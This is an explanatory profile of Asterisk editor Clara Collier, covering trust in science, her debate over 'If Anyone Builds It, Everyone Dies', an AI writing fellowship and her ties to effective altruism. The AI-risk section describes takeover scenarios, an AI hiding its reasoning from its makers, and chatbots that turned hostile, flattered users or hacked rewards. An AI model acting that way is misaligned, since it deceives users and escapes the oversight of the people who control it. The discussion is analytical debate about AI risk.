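Collier has some expert support. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pearson that trust fell during the pandemic partly because scientists failed to explain that new research might change their conclusions. Pearson also cites studies in which people found information more trustworthy when it came with an admission of uncertainty. These studies suggest that candour helps, but they can't show how much of the decline came from a lack of it.

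The timing doesn't fit climate science well. Trembath writes that trust in scientists was higher before climate change became a global issue, but in the General Social Survey it held up through three decades of climate campaigning. The gap in trust between the parties did open around 2005–10, so exaggeration about the climate may have put off some Republicans. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Druckman, Schulman and colleagues, 2024) and later research by the same group point to another explanation, which is that people changed parties. Religious voters, who trusted scientists less, moved towards the Republicans, while graduates moved towards the Democrats.

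Such sorting is too slow to explain why Republican confidence fell 22 points in about 20 months during the pandemic. Contradictory advice could have caused so fast a drop, but Democrats heard the same advice and their trust held up. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* is also awkward for Collier. It reports that confidence fell between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups the survey covered, including police officers and business leaders, who had made no exaggerated claims about viruses.

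People may also care less about accuracy than she assumes. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. Trust in scientists depended less on how expert people judged them to be than on whether people felt scientists were "on the side of people like them". Among those with low trust, 40% thought scientists cared more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, against one in ten of those with high trust. Overclaiming for a good cause could well create that impression, so it plausibly contributed to distrust, as Collier argues, but the polls don't support calling it "a big part".

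### Is there a rule for when to defer?

Collier says she has no good answer to how much deference she owes experts. But her examples suggest trusting science heavily on old, well-tested questions, like whether smoking causes cancer, and less on questions that are new or rest mainly on models. They also suggest being more careful when the speaker is promoting a cause, even a good one, and preferring writers who show how they reached their conclusions.

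The best argument for this approach is that a layperson can often follow it. Someone who can't redo an epidemiologist's analysis can find out how long scientists have studied a question and whether they still disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in a 2001 paper on how novices can choose between experts, recommended similar indirect evidence, including experts' track records, their biases and what other experts think. A stricter rule, such as always deferring, would have meant following the official advice in early 2020 even where it was wrong.

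The best argument against her answer is that it fails when people most need it. Science may be right "in the end", but a parent has to decide about a vaccine this week. Vaccine opponents also show their reasoning, often at great length, and a reader who skims the maths may miss the mistake. Collier also chose her friends' models after seeing which ones did well. Unless she had reason to trust them beforehand, she can't use their success to decide whom to believe next time, which is the problem of luck in the letter's title.

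I think the objection succeeds against the method as a general rule.

Collier's approach still works better if the reader also asks what happens if the amateurs are wrong. Wearing a mask in March 2020, when the CDC still advised healthy people not to, would have done little harm if it proved useless, whereas refusing a measles vaccine can kill a child. Readers can use that difference to distinguish many of her friends' decisions from those of the anti-vaccine acquaintances without judging who is smarter. This helps less when both choices carry serious risks, as with closing schools.

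## What has she said about AI, effective altruism and rationalism?

Collier tends to trust science most on old, well-tested questions, so she has little established science to rely on when judging AI risk. Nobody has yet built the systems people fear most, and researchers disagree about how they would behave. She has written fairly little about AI risk under her own name. Asterisk's editors have touched on it in unsigned texts, and outside writers have covered AI in the magazine, but neither is a reliable guide to her views because she often prints pieces she disagrees with.

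In Asterisk's founding post in May 2022, she asked for "smart writing about global catastrophic risks aimed at a wider audience". These risks include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and the request shows only that she thought more people should read about them. She explained her own position three years later, in an argument with her critics.

### How dangerous she thinks AI is

In September 2025 Collier published *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI since the 2000s. They think a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with foreseeable methods. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, published a rebuttal of the review on LessWrong,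 *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Collier replied to Harms and other readers in six comments that month, under the username suspected_spinozist.

She wrote that she would agree with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". She objected to the certainty. She saw "a pretty strong argument that we might be fine" because of gradual progress, though she did not think it guaranteed safety. If AI improves in steps, people may learn to control one generation before a stronger one arrives. She gave no date for superintelligence and no probability of disaster, so "unacceptably high" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% one.

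Collier thinks that what people should do about superintelligence depends on whether catastrophe is inevitable or only possible. If superintelligence is bound to kill everyone, the only sensible policy is to stop anyone from building it. If it only might, people have to compare risks and consider how earlier AIs will change the situation. One commenter added the caveat that Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence built soon and don't think a safe one is impossible forever.

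Much of her argument depends on how hard it would be for an AI to take over the world. Harms had defined the dangerous AI as one that could, and she asked why every misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's) should be that capable. Takeover stories often involve engineered organisms. The biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that an AI could produce these without many rounds of slow experiments in the real world, and she suspected that persuasion and prediction have similar limits. She therefore expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. In that range, the outcome depends on how people respond, including people with AIs of their own. She saw this as the difference between the book and *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which humanity fails because people make bad choices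 they could have avoided.

This is a good argument against certainty, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Slow experiments protect people only if they notice what the experiments are for, and an AI could get humans to run them. Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of AIs waiting for the day when an attack would succeed.

Harms and Collier also disagreed about whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Earlier space missions would help engineers plan how to deflect it, but the engineers would still have only one chance. Similarly, people can learn from failing to control a weak AI, but this gives them no practice on one strong enough to win. Harms is right about that, but Collier replied that no fixed level of intelligence makes an AI able to win. Her reply still matters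 because better defences would raise the level an AI needs and give people longer to practise.

After Collier's first reply, Harms agreed that the book does not prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. Collier admitted that she had been careless in writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, and had used "the most extreme formulation". A commenter then corrected her account of the book's story about an AI called Sable. She had written that Sable develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, but in the book the engineers build this in. Collier accepted the correction and pointed to a later page, where Sable's thoughts change again into a form its makers can't read. Another commenter thought the corrected version supported her argument equally well, though Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer it.

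She had less patience with the book's claim that "deep" capabilities will eventually defeat the "shallow" tricks companies use to control AI, which she called "just a decision about how to use adjectives". She asked how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one, why superhuman technical skill should come with a desire for power, and why all the copies of Sable would stay loyal to each other.

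In a later comment, she said she could think of many cases in which humans had dismissed worrying behaviour by AI, but few in which a model had simply been too hard to align. Developers had fixed Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that turned hostile in 2023, and the version of xAI's Grok that called itself MechaHitler in 2025. She blamed other problems, such as models intensely flattering their users, on the companies' incentives. Based on that record, she thought the technical problems might well be manageable, but that people could still "screw things up anyway through power-seeking or maybe just laziness". She allowed that future AIs might demand a much higher standard, but didn't think past failures could show this.

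A commenter replied that alignment had sometimes been fairly tricky even with existing models. Collier brought up reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. She thought companies could solve it but weren't making it a priority, and that it could be very bad in a smarter AI that sought power. Her examples come from the models of 2023 to 2025, most of them chatbots, so they are weak evidence about AIs that act on their own for long periods. It is also hard to tell whether a company is neglecting a problem or has left it alone because the fix costs too much or doesn't fully work.

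### The blogging fellowship

In mid-2025 Asterisk asked donors on Manifund for $70,000 to run a fellowship for people who knew a lot about AI but weren't comfortable writing in public. The editors wrote in the proposal that much of the recent writing on AI was "shallow or insular or both", and that they heard better conversations in AI offices than online. AI policy organisations had asked them to recommend writers, but they usually had nobody to suggest. The editors wanted people who took the potential of transformative AI seriously, but could write about safety research "critically and cogently" and explain it to people with different politics.

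Collier co-signed the proposal and was closely involved in it. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who offered to fund the project in full, had discussed the plans with her and expected her to help run it. Another donor, Austin Chen, wished someone would start an "Asterisk-quality magazine for AI safety itself", so he evidently didn't consider Asterisk an AI safety magazine.

According to the proposal, Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the magazine's earlier programmes. The editors wanted a wider range of donors, especially for work on AI, so that neither they nor their fellows would seem too close to "any one organization or perspective".

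Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship*, a call for applications, offered 15 people a $1,000 stipend to write three posts over six weeks, from 24 August to 6 October 2025. The mentors included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Dean Ball, whom the call listed as working in the White House science office. Suggested subjects included detailed accounts of what AI can and can't do in particular fields, readable assessments of safety research, and what a good future with advanced AI might look like. More than 900 people applied, according to a newsletter post excerpted in Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, and the first group wrote about subjects including law, biosecurity and space.

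The editors have also avoided taking sides on how AI will affect jobs. In the unsigned note that opens issue 15, *All Work and No Play* (2026), they describe economists who expect new kinds of work and others whose models end with no human labour. They add in brackets that some people think "we might have much bigger problems to worry about".

### Writing and editing with AI

Collier told McKenzie in October 2025 that she finds it very hard to know what she thinks before she has written it down. Even with an outline, she has to work out how one argument leads to the next. When a transition doesn't work, it is often because she hasn't thought through how the two ideas connect. She couldn't imagine using AI for these early stages, because she "just wouldn't be thinking about things in the same way".

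She didn't think much of AI feedback either. When she edits, she outlines the draft in reverse and checks whether the argument implies what the author thinks it does. She thought the models weren't "quite there". But she had smart friends who got good feedback from them, and she said the trouble "could just be user error". She also pointed out that AI helps her with programming, which she isn't especially good at, but she edits for a living, so its failure to help her there didn't mean it was bad at editing.

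McKenzie had been pleasantly surprised. He asks a model to read a draft as several different people, such as a particular venture capitalist, and finds the reactions useful even when they are wrong. He gave a model, probably Claude Opus 4, one paragraph at a time of a piece he thought might have legal consequences, and asked it to identify the subtext. He ranked the model in the top half of everyone he had worked with, including professional magazine editors. Collier, who already advised her fellows to picture particular readers, said she should try his method.

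Their experiences don't really conflict. McKenzie wanted to know how readers would take a passage, while Collier wanted to know whether an argument held together, and a model could be good at the first and poor at the second. Collier's complaint about feedback concerns the models of 2025, and better ones could make it out of date. But she would still have a reason to write her own early drafts however good the models became, because she writes them to find out what she thinks.

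Collier also said that magazines can't just hand copy editing to AI, because it involves judgements like the ones about Chinese names. She was less protective of the mechanical parts, saying that many copy editors she has worked with can't format a Chicago-style footnote. McKenzie thought Claude Opus could "almost certainly" format one.

### Her place in the two movements

In the founding post, Collier wrote about effective altruism as an insider. Three years later she told McKenzie that she "was" in the rationalist community, but she was talking about 2022, so the past tense doesn't show that she has left. In the same interview, she described herself and McKenzie as "in or adjacent to" communities that care about how institutions produce knowledge.

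She has also helped to judge applications for ACX Grants, a programme in which Scott Alexander and other donors fund small projects, many proposed by readers of his blog. Passages from the blog collected in the index entry *Clara Collier* name her as one of two overall evaluators for 2024 and list her under "Meta" for 2025.

On the EA Forum she has mostly commented on practical matters. *All of Clara Collier's Comments + Replies* includes some comments from early 2025, when the Trump administration paused foreign aid, including PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. She advised people to call their senators and representatives, especially Republicans, to ask for an exemption and mention that a Republican president had started the programme. Another user thought it mattered more whether PEPFAR kept its funding after the pause. Collier answered that the executive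 could not legally cancel money from Congress, though it "still might happen".

She kept the movement's internal quarrels out of the magazine's plans, but she joined at least one herself, over how Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported new projects, had treated former workers. Nonlinear's co-founder Kat Woods had accused one of them, known as Alice, of falsely claiming to run her own organisation. Collier checked that one accusation against quotations and screenshots. She argued that using Nonlinear's bank account and office support would be perfectly normal for an organisation it sponsored. She knew this kind of arrangement well because Asterisk had started out under one. Woods replied that Alice had only managed a Nonlinear project, and cited meeting minutes.

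Other writers have criticized the two movements more broadly in Asterisk. In issue 1, Kelsey Piper, a journalist and effective altruist, reviewed MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. The book introduces longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Asterisk's introduction to the review calls MacAskill's views "eccentric – even within the movement he founded". If they are, the book could mislead newcomers, the readers Collier wanted for the magazine, about what most longtermists believe.

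In issue 8, Asterisk ran Sheon Han's "Rat Traps", on whether the rationalist blogs need to "update", rationalists' word for changing one's mind in response to evidence. According to the GPT-4o summary in the EA Forum's repost of Asterisk, Han thinks the blogs are becoming stale because of insular jargon, repetition and a showy obsession with single subjects, and that their writers should draw on a wider range of influences. The editors made a similar complaint about AI writing in their fellowship proposal.

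The same issue included Tom Ough's history of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that popularised the idea of existential risk and closed in 2024. Going by the summary, the history is more sympathetic than critical. Ough blames the closure on administrative friction and changing priorities at the institutions around the centre, and credits it with a lasting influence. His account is hard to reconcile with the essay on research universities that Collier published two issues later, in which university bureaucracy allows research to flourish.
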